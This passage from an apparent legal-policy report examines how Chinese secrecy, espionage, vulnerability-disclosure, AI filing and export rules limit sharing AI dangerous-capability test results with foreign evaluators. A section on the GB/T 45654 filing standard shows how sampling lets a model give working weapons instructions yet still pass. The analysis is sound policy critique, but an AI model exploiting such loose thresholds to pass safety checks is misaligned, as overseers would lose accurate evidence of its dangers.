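Data can also become secret when someone combines it. The 2025 rules apply to collections that reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the law's definition, even if no list covers them. The holder must protect such a collection and report it to the ministry in charge. A single model's score on a hacking test may be harmless, but three years of scores from every major Chinese developer would show a foreign government how the country's cyber abilities were developing. A long-running exchange of test results might therefore start lawfully and become unlawful later, even if neither side changed the kind of data it sent.

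Local rules add further detail. Henan province's secrecy measures, for example, took effect in February 2026.

### The work secrets clause

The 2024 revision added work secrets to the law. Article 64 covers matters that state bodies and units dealing with state secrets produce or obtain in carrying out their functions. These matters are not state secrets, but disclosing them would have "certain adverse effects". The body concerned must protect them under separate rules on work secrets.

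The work secrets clause became vaguer as it went through the legislature. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) compares the October 2023 draft with the final text. The draft covered leaks that would obstruct a body's normal work or harm national security or the public interest, and it required the body to designate the material as a work secret. The final version omits both the specific harms and the duty to designate.

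The implementing regulations require each central ministry to define the work secrets of its own field and report the list to the secrecy administration. The industry ministry could thus decide that its research institutes' unpublished model evaluations are work secrets. CBL Translations' *China Law Library* reports a worry among international businesses that such agency rules will steadily widen official secrecy. But it also describes work secrets as fundamentally different from state secrets, because a leak does much less damage and the protection is weaker. The penalties support that view, since in serious cases the regulations provide for disciplinary action against the managers and staff responsible.

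The threat of discipline may be enough to stop a state employee from sharing a report. CAICT researchers who shared one with a foreign office would risk their careers, and the office could offer them nothing in return.

Private developers are in a better position, since the duty falls on the public body. If a company sends its own test report to a ministry, the ministry has "obtained" it and may have to protect its copy. Nothing in Article 64 plainly turns the company's copy into a work secret. The ministry's comments on the report are another matter, and so are any test questions it supplied. (The confidentiality of documents in the CAC's filing procedure raises a similar problem.)

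### Espionage without a classified document

Before 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law's ban on obtaining or supplying information focused on state secrets and intelligence. The revised law, in force since 1 July 2023, also covers other documents, data, materials and items that relate to national security and interests. Such material does not have to be classified or marked secret, and there is no list of what it includes.

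The law's revised Article 4 can apply to foreign institutions and individuals that are not spy agencies, and to people in China who work with them, even if the information is not a state secret. A foreign testing body could therefore be covered without any link to an intelligence service. CBL Translations describes the article more narrowly, as applying when a foreign espionage organisation receives state secrets from someone in China.

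The text bans only the *unlawful* provision of such material. A developer that had cleared a log with the CAC and obtained any necessary export licence could argue that it had provided the log lawfully. That argument would be weaker if the developer had used the March 2024 exemption to skip the CAC's assessment and the log turned out to contain a way into a hospital's computers.

The breadth of the law matters most for dangerous-capability tests, because evaluators cannot know beforehand what they will find. A team might agree to share the results of a routine coding test and then discover that the model had found a serious flaw in widely used Chinese software. The flaw would relate to national security, and separate rules govern whom the team may tell about it. If the agreement required the team to send all its results within a week, complying could well break the law. A workable agreement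 would need to let the Chinese side withhold results after seeing them, which would make the exchange less useful to the other side.

State security officers, who enforce this law, can also look into breaches of other rules. Yin and colleagues expect the CAC, the police or the state security authorities to act against unapproved exports of high-technology data relevant to national security.

### One test, three sponsors

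In another hypothetical test, a model attacks 40 simulated industrial control systems and breaks into 12. If a foreign testing body asks for the results, the developer's legal position depends heavily on who sponsored the test.

If the developer ran the test on its own initiative, with its own questions and staff, the results are primarily its trade secret. New trade secret rules took effect on 1 June 2026 and, according to Digital Watch's *China tightens controls on technology leaks with updated secrecy laws*, expressly cover data, algorithms and code. The rules protect a business from others who take or disclose its secrets, so they do not stop the owner from sharing its own. The developer could probably release the score of 12 out of 40 once it had complied with the data rules. The 12 successful attacks are more dangerous, and the developer would have to consider whether they should be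 a science and technology secret.

If a ministry commissioned the test from a state laboratory or a company, the results may be a work secret. If the ministry supplied classified questions, the results may also be a state secret, because a document that summarises, edits or elaborates classified material takes on that material's classification level. This is called derived classification, and the 2025 rules require an organisation to apply it even if it has no power to classify anything itself. The rules exclude documents that arise from classified work without repeating its content. A bare score might be excluded on that ground, though the laboratory would surely ask the ministry before relying on it.

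The 2015 rules impose further duties for work on classified research projects. The sponsor, the institution, the project leader and the researchers must sign secrecy undertakings. The institution must review papers, patent applications and foreign exchanges in advance, and in principle it may not employ foreigners on the project.

Tests for the military or police are the most closely guarded. The Central Military Commission draws up the lists of military secrets, and the 2015 science rules leave defence technology to other regulations. The police and state security bodies classify material in their own fields. A company that does weapons research needs a secrecy licence, and the implementing regulations normally require staff at any company doing classified work to be Chinese citizens. A foreign evaluator could not join such a test, and the results would almost certainly be state secrets.

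| | Developer's own test | State laboratory or state contract | Military or police test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely status of results | Trade secret, with a possible state secret in the dangerous parts | Work secret, or state secret if based on classified material | State secret |
| Who decides | The developer at first, then science or secrecy officials if in doubt | The commissioning body | The military, police or state security authorities |
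| Chance of sharing abroad | Fair for scores, poor for working attacks | Low without the commissioning body's consent | Close to none |

One developer may fall in all three columns. If it adapts a civilian model for the police, the same engineers may test both versions with many of the same questions. The developer would have to separate the two projects from the start, with different staff and computers, to keep the civilian results available for an exchange.

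Chinese law allows even state secrets to be sent abroad with approval. Organisations must follow the state's rules when they give a secret to a foreign recipient, and the implementing regulations require a review and a secrecy agreement. Under the 2015 rules on science and technology secrets, a provincial department or a central ministry can approve the release of confidential material, but only a central ministry can approve the release of secret material. Top secret material may not in principle go abroad, and any exception also needs the science ministry's approval. These rules identify who could approve sharing a classified test result with the UK, but the Data Security Law does not name the authority that could approve sharing a harmless one.

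### Staff who need permission to travel

Secrecy law also requires employees in posts that involve state secrets to get approval before leaving China. The authorities must refuse approval if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Zhang's newspaper report on the 2023 draft, *China to tighten its state secrets law in biggest revision*, noted that the restriction would continue for a period after someone left the job or retired. The final law kept this provision and also limits where former employees may work during that period.

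The implementing regulations require cleared staff to have secrecy training before travelling abroad and to report on the trip afterwards. Under the 2015 rules, staff cleared for science and technology secrets must also tell their institution before taking part in an exchange with foreign counterparts and go through a secrecy review before publishing a paper. A cleared evaluator from a state laboratory might therefore need permission to attend a workshop in London even if all the material presented there were already public.

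These rules do not cover a private developer's engineers unless they hold posts that involve state secrets. A foreign testing body that wants to discuss methods (request 6) would therefore find it easier to talk to those engineers than to a state evaluator who knows more about official tests.

### Deterrence and the record of open publication

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2024 revision changed. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that it made the text clearer without increasing the risks for companies. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* describes most of the changes as modernisation but finds the new category of work secrets poorly defined. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the revision mainly affects government agencies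 and enterprises with access to state secrets, but advises multinationals that deal with these organisations to be careful too.

These assessments are about ordinary business, and a company that sells software can usually avoid official secrets. The results of a hacking test, however, are close to the core of what the law protects, and a foreign government that asks for them will find that the incentives on the Chinese side favour refusal. On paper, officials can face discipline for classifying too much as well as too little, but a laboratory that withholds a harmless result will rarely suffer for it. One that releases a secret may have to show that no unauthorised person learned of it, because 2018 rules on leak cases otherwise treat a secret that has gone beyond its permitted circle as leaked. The same rules count sending a secret over the internet without approved protection as a leak,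 so a state evaluator who tried classified test questions on an American model through an ordinary API would break them.

However, the vagueness of the law has not frightened Chinese AI researchers into silence. Companies publish the weights of strong models, Shanghai AI Laboratory has published test questions on chemical, biological and cyber weapons, and CAICT has publicly rated two Chinese models high risk. CnAISDA was launched around a summit in Paris.

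But the laboratories chose what to publish and could leave out whatever worried them. DeepSeek's reported tests for self-replication and offensive hacking are still unpublished, though secrecy law may not be the reason, since Western companies also withhold such results. Still, the law is least clear about a laboratory's unpublished work, and giving that work to a foreign government on request would look far worse to an investigator than posting a paper online.

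Vague secrecy law therefore probably deters more sharing than it forbids, though mainly in private transfers of unpublished results (request 5). A foreign testing body might do better to ask a Chinese laboratory to publish a result than to send it privately. State laboratories must review material for secrets before they release it. But once a result is lawfully public, officials may no longer classify it, and the foreign government can read it.

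## Software vulnerability rules and the Alibaba Cloud case

Not every result can be published, because a test of a model's hacking ability may find real flaws in software in use. Chinese law limits whom the finder may tell about such a flaw before it is public. A flaw that attackers could use before the software's maker knows about it is called a zero-day.

Many hacking tests use old flaws to avoid this problem, but even they can turn up new ones. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, asks a model to trigger known bugs in open-source programs. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), testing also produced 759 crashes in versions where the known bugs had been fixed, and manual checks confirmed nine zero-days. Other projects look for new flaws on purpose. In August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws.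 Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software.

### Whom a finder may tell

In July 2021, the industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued rules on flaws in "network products", a term that covers hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists separate duties for companies that provide products, for organisations that run networks, and for people and organisations that look for flaws or publish them.

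Article 7 contains the best-known duty. A provider that learns of a flaw in its own product must check it, arrange a fix and report it to the industry ministry's vulnerability platform within two days. If the flaw is in another supplier's component, the provider must also tell that supplier.

Accounts of the rules differ on who else has to report. Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. Duan and Xie write that the two-day duty applies only to product providers and that the rules merely encourage others who find flaws to report them. Yin and colleagues write in their 2026 guide to Chinese cybersecurity law that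 the duty also applies to network operators. Duan and Xie's reading is probably the safest, since they go through the duties group by group. On that reading, an evaluator who finds a flaw in somebody else's software has no legal duty to tell the ministry.

Article 9 bars anyone who finds a flaw from giving undisclosed information about it to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's provider. This ban is stricter than Article 36 of the Data Security Law because it covers every kind of foreign recipient and has no procedure for seeking approval. It therefore applies to a foreign testing body even if that body has no enforcement powers.

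Finders also may not publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. If they think early publication is necessary, they must assess the flaw jointly with the provider and report to the industry and public security ministries, which handle publication. Finders may never publish or supply programs made specifically for attacks that exploit flaws.

The fines are modest. According to Duan and Xie, a finder that breaks these rules first gets a warning and an order to correct the breach. If it refuses, or if the consequences are serious, it can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the staff responsible 5,000 to 50,000 yuan each. The authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. Product providers can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. People who use flaws in attacks, or who unlawfully collect, sell or publish them, can be detained for up to 15 days and barred from key cybersecurity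 posts for five years, or for life after a criminal conviction. An evaluator who passed a zero-day to a foreign government would also risk breaking the secrecy and espionage laws, which carry much heavier penalties.

Keeping a flaw quiet until there is a fix is normal practice in other countries too, because attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime. In October 2026, details of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, became public before fixes were ready. Researchers had found the flaws using AI. Hacking attempts then rose into the millions, according to ChinaTechNews' *Millions of hacking attempts as companies, governments rush to patch PHP flaws* (2026).

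Foreign critics object mainly to flaws being reported to the Chinese government. The US commission says that the Ministry of State Security uses these flaws for espionage. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) studied the rules in *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. According to The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, their study shows that state-sponsored hackers receive the reported flaws. Schneier took a milder view in 2021, writing that the ban on sharing flaws abroad just blocked the trade in cyber weapons and left researchers free to warn foreign makers.

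The critics' concern applies to a foreign government's tests of a model hosted in China (requests 1 and 3). If officials in London ask the model to attack real software and it finds a zero-day, the developer's logs in Hangzhou will contain the flaw. The developer's staff could then report the flaw to the ministry before the software's maker had a fix. It is also unclear whether the developer has "provided" a flaw to a foreigner when its model returns one in an answer. A foreign testing body could avoid both problems by using only flaws that are already known, or by running published weights on its own computers (request 2).

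### Alibaba Cloud and the Log4j flaw

A few months after the rules took effect, the ministry showed how it viewed late reporting. Log4j is a free component that developers around the world have built into their software to record its activity. In late 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found a flaw in Log4j that let an attacker take complete control of a vulnerable system. Chen reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j.

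ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability* dates Chen's report to 24 November. Apache released a fix on 6 December. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December, 15 days after Apache did. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended for six months its partnership with Alibaba Cloud to share information on cyber threats. The ministry would then reconsider the partnership based on the company's internal reforms, according to Asia Financial.

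ZDNet quotes the ministry as complaining that Alibaba Cloud had failed to report "in a timely manner" and had not effectively supported its work on cyber threats. The ministry did not object to Chen telling Apache, which Article 9 allows because Apache provides the product. The 2021 rules do not require a company to report to the government *first*, although the South China Morning Post described the offence as failing to do so. A company can tell the maker and the ministry on the same day.

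The reported sanction, suspension of the partnership, was also not one of the penalties in the 2021 rules. According to SecurityWeek, the partnership was part of an information-sharing scheme that the ministry had run since late 2019. The suspension did not stop Alibaba Cloud from selling its services.

It is unclear whether Alibaba Cloud broke the two-day rule. Log4j was Apache's product, so Alibaba Cloud was only the finder of the flaw in Log4j itself, and Duan and Xie read the rules as encouraging finders to report, not requiring them to. But if Alibaba Cloud's own products contained Log4j, it was also a provider of affected products and had two days to report. The ministry did not have to settle the question because it suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine.

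The case makes it risky for an AI evaluator to rely on the narrow reading of the reporting duty. One of China's largest technology companies warned the foreign maker, as the rules allow, and was still disciplined for not telling the ministry. A laboratory that depends on the ministry for funding, contracts or permits will probably report any serious flaw at once, whether or not it has to.

### Sorting 40 flaws

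In the earlier hypothetical test, a model attacked simulated control systems. Suppose a Chinese evaluator instead runs a model against real software and it finds 40 flaws. Twenty-eight are already public and fixed. The other 12 are unpatched and in software made outside China. A foreign testing body asks for the results (request 5).

| Material | To the software's maker | To a foreign government |
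|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of the 28 fixed flaws | Yes | Yes, under these rules |
| Descriptions of the 12 unpatched flaws | Yes | No, until they are public |
| Working attack programs | Probably, if needed to reproduce a flaw | Very risky, even for fixed flaws |
| Score without details of the flaws | Yes | Probably |

The 28 fixed flaws are no longer "undisclosed", so the ban on sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners does not cover them. The programs that the model wrote to exploit them could still be a legal problem, because many computers will still be running the old versions. An evaluator could argue that a program written for a safety test is not made for attacks, but relying on that argument would be risky if the log is full of working code. The draft export controls of October 2026 on AI-enabled hacking technology could add a licence requirement.

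The evaluator may report the 12 unpatched flaws to the makers of the affected software, and after the Alibaba case it would be wise to tell the ministry on the same day. It is not allowed to send them to CAISI or the UK institute. The exception for makers would cover a government only if that government provided the software. However, a maker in California could pass the report on to CAISI, because the 2021 rules apply to finders in China. The foreign government might therefore learn of the flaws from the makers, though not necessarily that a Chinese model had found them.

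These rules allow the evaluator to discuss a flaw with anyone once it is public, but that may take a long time. Anthropic (2026), which runs a similar programme with its own models, had reported 5,087 flaws to the makers of open-source software by 2 November and knew of fixes for 629, about one in eight. At that rate, one or two of the 12 flaws would have been fixed. Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 findings on 18 August 2026, and noze counted only 53 with details disclosed.

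The score is the easiest part to share. A statement that the model found 40 flaws, 12 of them unpatched, would not help anyone to attack a computer, so it is hard to see it as information about a vulnerability. Chinese organisations already publish figures of this kind:

- Z.ai's register gives the number of findings still under embargo, their severity and the names of those who submitted them, including laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities.
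- The founder of the security company 360 said in June 2026 that its AI had found 3,432 flaws and that the government had confirmed 105, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos* (2026).
- In October 2026 CAICT announced that 360's system had passed its test of flaw-finding AI. The test had 12 requirements, covering matters such as accuracy and degree of automation, as 人民邮电报's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reported.

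These were public announcements, whereas a private report to a foreign government might still need approval under the Data Security Law or count as a work secret. The score also has to stay general, because if the evaluator wrote that five of the unpatched flaws were in the login page of one small program, a reader with a capable model might find them in an afternoon. But a bare score is of little use to a foreign testing body, which could not check that the 12 flaws were real or judge how dangerous they were. Judging by the CyberGym figures, which include about 84 crashes for each confirmed zero-day, a model's raw count can be badly inflated.

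### Have the rules changed for flaws found by AI?

The 2021 rules do not distinguish between flaws found by people and flaws found by models. Nothing adopted by early December 2026 appears to have changed this, and Yin and colleagues still treat the rules as current law.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 provides for state support for AI research and closer monitoring of AI risks, and the law now encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity. These provisions are too general to change the rules on whom the finder of a vulnerability may tell. The amendment also revised the law's penalties, on which the 2021 vulnerability rules rely, so Duan and Xie's figures for the fines may be out of date.

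A new edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September 2026. According to the news site Zerkalo, it gives special attention to AI agents and to risks such as excessive permissions and stolen login details. These risks concern the security of the agents themselves more than the flaws they find in other software. That month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a system to control AI risks to be set up quickly, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities, so it seems unlikely to want looser limits on sending them abroad.

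The number of flaws may force some change anyway. Chang Che, a writer for *The New Yorker*, argued in November 2026 that China's centralised system is good at collecting flaws but much worse at getting them fixed. Che cites figures from the security company Censys showing that, a week after the PHP flaw became public, the United States had patched more than a quarter of its vulnerable services and China only 4 per cent. Slow patching by website owners is weak evidence against the reporting rules, which mainly bind the companies that make the software. But an AI system can now send those companies hundreds of possible flaws at once, most of which may be false alarms. The companies must report the real flaws within two days, and they may need longer than that to identify them.

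## The generative AI measures and the model filing system

The vulnerability rules matter only when a test finds a flaw, but the CAC's filing system covers nearly every chatbot offered to the Chinese public. Before launch, the developer must test the model and give the results to the state. A foreign testing body might reasonably ask for the same results, since the developer has already run the tests.

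The model filing system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other central bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August.

### Which models the measures cover

Article 2 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) covers anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 includes services provided through an API, so selling only API access does not exempt a developer. The English text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

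The exemption covers much of what a foreign testing body would want. The measures do not apply when a developer lets the UK AI Security Institute examine an unreleased model (request 3) or sends it a copy of the weights (request 4), because in neither case is the developer offering anything to the mainland public. Other laws may still apply. The exemption probably also covers a special version with some filters switched off, as long as only the foreign testers can access it.

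The measures do apply to a model that is already open to the public (request 1). They contain no rule against foreign users, but Article 14 could cause trouble for a foreign tester. A provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must act against that user, for example by limiting or ending the service. It must also keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. A tester who sends 500 questions about nerve agents from an ordinary account looks like such a user. The tester would need to arrange the test with the developer first, and the developer might then have to explain to a regulator why it left the account open.

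Article 6 encourages international exchange and cooperation on generative AI "in an equal and mutually beneficial way". A developer that wanted to take part in an exchange could cite this article, though it gives nobody a right to share a model.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that the measures do not define. The draft of April 2023 would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The narrower final wording seems to have made little difference. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that in practice filing applies to all public-facing AI services in China, including chatbots, image generators and APIs open to users.

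### From self-assessment to the CAC's list

Suppose the Hangzhou developer wants to launch a new chatbot. It faces two filings with similar names. The older one, algorithm filing, dates from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. A company completes it online, within ten working days of starting the service. Model filing is more demanding and comes before launch. A company that only builds an application on somebody else's filed model has a lighter duty, called registration, which the local CAC office handles. Guangzhou's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in that city, sets out the differences. (None of this has anything to do with the registration of technology exports, which is a matter for the commerce authorities.)

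Developers preparing a model filing work from a voluntary national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for model filing. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud are among the companies that helped draft it and have to meet it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the standard into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

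The developer first takes a random sample from each source of training data, such as a website or an open dataset, and rejects the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It samples again after collecting the data, then filters all of it before training begins.

Next it assembles a list of sensitive keywords and three banks of test questions. The standard's reference methods give these figures:

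| Material | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries | None |
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused in a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused in a sample of 300 |

The developer carries out the 90 per cent test twice. Staff judge one sample of answers by hand, and software such as a keyword filter or a classifier checks another. The last question bank detects models that pass the other tests by refusing everything. It has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot cannot refuse to answer whenever a user mentions these subjects. The developer should update the keywords weekly and the questions monthly.

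The developer then sends its file to the local CAC office. According to Pi and colleagues, the file describes the model's data sources, architecture and safeguards, and includes a security self-assessment. For a large model, it also contains the service agreement, data labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. Officials talk repeatedly with the company and test the model, although no published rule clearly provides for this stage. The provincial office then sends the application to the national CAC. If the national CAC accepts it, the service gets a number and is added to a public list.

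In February 2026, Beijing officials said that filings there took two months on average after the city began giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). During that time, a model is finished enough for officials to test but not yet public. A foreign testing body could test it then without delaying the launch, provided the developer had any other approvals it needed.

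After launch, the developer must report any change to the information it filed within ten working days of the change, and the standard calls for a new internal assessment after every important update to the model.

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 services and registration for 955 applications, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). That is an increase of almost 500 filed services in ten months, so officials probably could not have examined each one in much depth.

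### What the tests measure

The 31 risks in the standard fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy;
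- two failures of accuracy or usefulness in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) connects the standards to the leadership's worry that chatbots will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The standard also includes some ordinary security requirements, under which developers should check their code for vulnerabilities, look for hidden backdoors in the model and watch for malicious inputs.

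None of the 31 risks is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or a model that escapes human control. A chatbot that explained how to make a nerve agent would presumably fail under the risks covering terrorism or harm to health. But the standard does not require any questions on the subject, and the pass marks are loose enough for a model to pass despite a serious weakness.

A developer could put all its weapons questions under terrorism and include only the minimum number. The main bank would have 50 such questions out of 2,000, so about 25 would appear in a sample of 1,000. The model could answer all of them with working instructions and lose only 2.5 percentage points, when it can lose 10 and still pass. The refusal test is stricter but has the same weakness. If 20 of its 500 questions were about weapons, about 12 would appear in a sample of 300, and a model that answered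 those 12 and refused the rest would score 96 per cent, just above the pass mark. Officials who saw the 12 answers would surely object, but they could not detect the problem from the score alone.

The filing tests check whether a chatbot gives unacceptable answers, while dangerous-capability tests measure what a model can do. A dangerous-capability test might, for example, give the model hacking tools and a simulated network and measure how far it gets. A model could refuse every improper request in the filing tests and still be very good at hacking once someone had trained away its refusals.

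Zhang and colleagues reach a similar judgement about Chinese rules as a whole, which they say mainly address harmful content and security problems. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks, and they see the standard's numerical thresholds as a useful precedent. Voluntary schemes already go further. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a risk framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable danger. The framework covers hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A developer that followed it would have the kind of results a foreign testing body wants, but the filing standard does not require them.

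The 2026 additions brought new types of product into the filing system but barely changed the range of dangers it covers. The CAC's latest batch of 133 filed services includes three that run on phones and one that imitates a human companion. Separate measures on human-like services, which took effect in July 2026, forbid providers to give users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). A foreign government would be a third party, so real conversations from a companion chatbot would be especially hard to share.

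In December 2026 the cyber bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security said that filing is a procedure for entering the market and does not prove that a service is safe. The bureau was mainly addressing companies that build on a filed model and assume they need no assessment of their own, as Yicai's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全 需要我们共同维护* (2026) reported. Foreign testing bodies should not treat a filing number as proof of safety either.

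### The public list and the British register

A foreign government that looked up a Chinese model on the CAC's list would learn very little. Pi and colleagues compared China's registers with the British register, which follows the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. In China, the detailed technical material goes to the regulator. For algorithm filings, the public sees the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, its main purpose and the filing number. The CAC publishes these entries in batches as Word documents, and there is no searchable database.

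The British register is a public website with search filters. Its entries describe how a tool works, which data it uses, and its risks and safeguards. The register covers tools used by public bodies, mainly in central government, while the Chinese system is aimed at companies. Nobody in government verifies the British entries, and a department that fails to file one faces no formal penalty. In one entry, for a tool that rates the risk of domestic abuse, the police promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found in 2025 that the police had not added it to the entry, and learned only from other sources that the project was on hold.

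The British public can read a longer entry than the Chinese public, but no official has checked it, whereas the Chinese entry is backed by a file that officials are supposed to have checked. How thoroughly they check these files is unknown. Pi and colleagues worked from published documents and could not observe the reviews, but they doubt that the authorities have the capacity to verify everything companies send them.

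The list does show which companies have launched services and roughly when, so a testing body can tell that a model has been through filing and that a file on it exists.

### Whether a developer may share its file

The Interim Measures contain no general ban on a company showing its model to foreigners. But they create a confidential file on the model, and a developer would have to decide whether it could give the same documents to a foreign government.

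Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections and to explain their training data and algorithms to officials. Officials and others who take part in assessments or inspections must protect the state secrets, commercial secrets and personal information they learn, and must not "leak or unlawfully provide" them to others, in AGORA's text. This duty would cover an outside laboratory that tested the model for the CAC, but it does not bind the company that submitted the file.

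Under the Interim Measures, then, the developer may send its own report abroad. It would still have to clear the report under the rules on data, secrecy and exports, which would affect some parts of the file more than others.

| Part of the file | Main obstacle to sharing it abroad |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment scores | Few, beyond the general data rules |
| Data sources and model design | Trade secrets; possible export controls |
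| The company's own test questions | Few, unless they contain dangerous details |
| Blocked keywords | Political sensitivity; possible work secrets |
| Officials' comments and test questions | Likely work secrets |

The keyword list may be the most awkward item. The standard requires at least 200 entries for each of the eight risks in the "core values" group, or at least 1,600 in total. The list would give a foreign government a fairly detailed picture of what Chinese chatbots must not discuss. It is probably just a business document if the company compiled it alone. But if officials supplied or corrected some entries, those entries may be work secrets, and the company might not remember which ones they were.

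Article 11 requires providers to keep users' inputs and usage records confidential and bars them from *illegally* giving these to others. Because the ban covers only illegal sharing, the article does not rule out sharing altogether, and a developer has to check the rules on personal information to see what is allowed.

The main deterrent is probably the developer's relationship with its regulator, the CAC. A developer that launches several models a year needs the CAC's acceptance repeatedly, and part of the review happens in conversations that no published rule governs. An official annoyed by an unannounced transfer to Washington could delay the next model by asking a few more questions about it, without having to prove a violation. The CAC is also an active enforcer. By July 2026, the first phase of its campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products,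 according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). A sensible developer would tell the CAC before sharing anything from its file, even though the measures do not require it to.

The developer could avoid most of these problems by writing a new report for the foreign testing body, based on the same tests but without the keyword list, the officials' comments and the design details. The new report would be easier to clear, but it would mostly contain scores on political content, discrimination and privacy, not on the dangerous capabilities that CAISI and the UK institute test for.

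A foreign government could also ask the CAC for the file directly. Article 19 would then be an obstacle, because it forbids the officials who hold the file from providing commercial secrets "unlawfully". That word suggests that they could share them if a law or an agreement between the two governments allowed it. The developer's consent might also be enough for its own secrets, but the measures do not address that case.

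### The Cybersecurity Law and future tests

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, does not change who may see a filed report. Its AI article, described earlier, states policy and sets no procedure for testing models, either domestically or with foreigners. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) note in *Who Governs the Machine?* that the amendments also extend the law's reach outside China. An ordinary test of a public chatbot has little to do with the security of Chinese networks, but a foreign tester who tried to break into the developer's servers would take a real legal risk.

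The new article may matter more for future CAC rules. CAC rules that add to companies' duties need a basis in higher law. The Interim Measures cite four laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, which now expressly mentions AI risk assessment. The CAC would therefore have a stronger legal basis than in 2023 if it added tests for hacking or biological weapons to the filing procedure. A general AI law could go further, and Merits & Tree reported in July 2026 that the NDRC, the economic planning agency, had promised to speed up work on one.

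Foreign testing bodies might welcome such tests, because the results would be much closer to what they look for. But secrecy law would make the results harder to obtain, especially if the state ordered the test and supplied the questions.

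## The technology export rules, TikTok's algorithm and the sale of Manus

China's export rules might stop a developer from sending a foreign government a copy of an unreleased model (request 4), although the CAC's filing rules do not. MOFCOM runs two licensing systems, and the developer's lawyers would have to check both.

The older system covers civilian technology. It is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the State Council's 2002 regulations on importing and exporting technology, and its central document is the technology export catalogue. The newer system covers dual-use items, which are goods, technologies and services with both civilian and military uses. It is based on the Export Control Law of 2020 and has its own lists.

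The legislature revised the Foreign Trade Law in December 2025, effective 1 March 2026. *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (Wei, 2025) shows the old and new texts side by side. The revision adds the protection of national sovereignty, security and development interests to the law's purposes in Article 1.

### Three classes and a two-step licence

MOFCOM and the science ministry first issued the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025. A MOFCOM spokesperson explained the system at the last revision, in remarks translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). There are three classes:

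- **Prohibited:** nobody may export the technology.
- **Restricted:** the exporter needs a licence.
- **Free:** anything the catalogue does not list. The exporter needs no licence but must register the contract with the commerce authorities.

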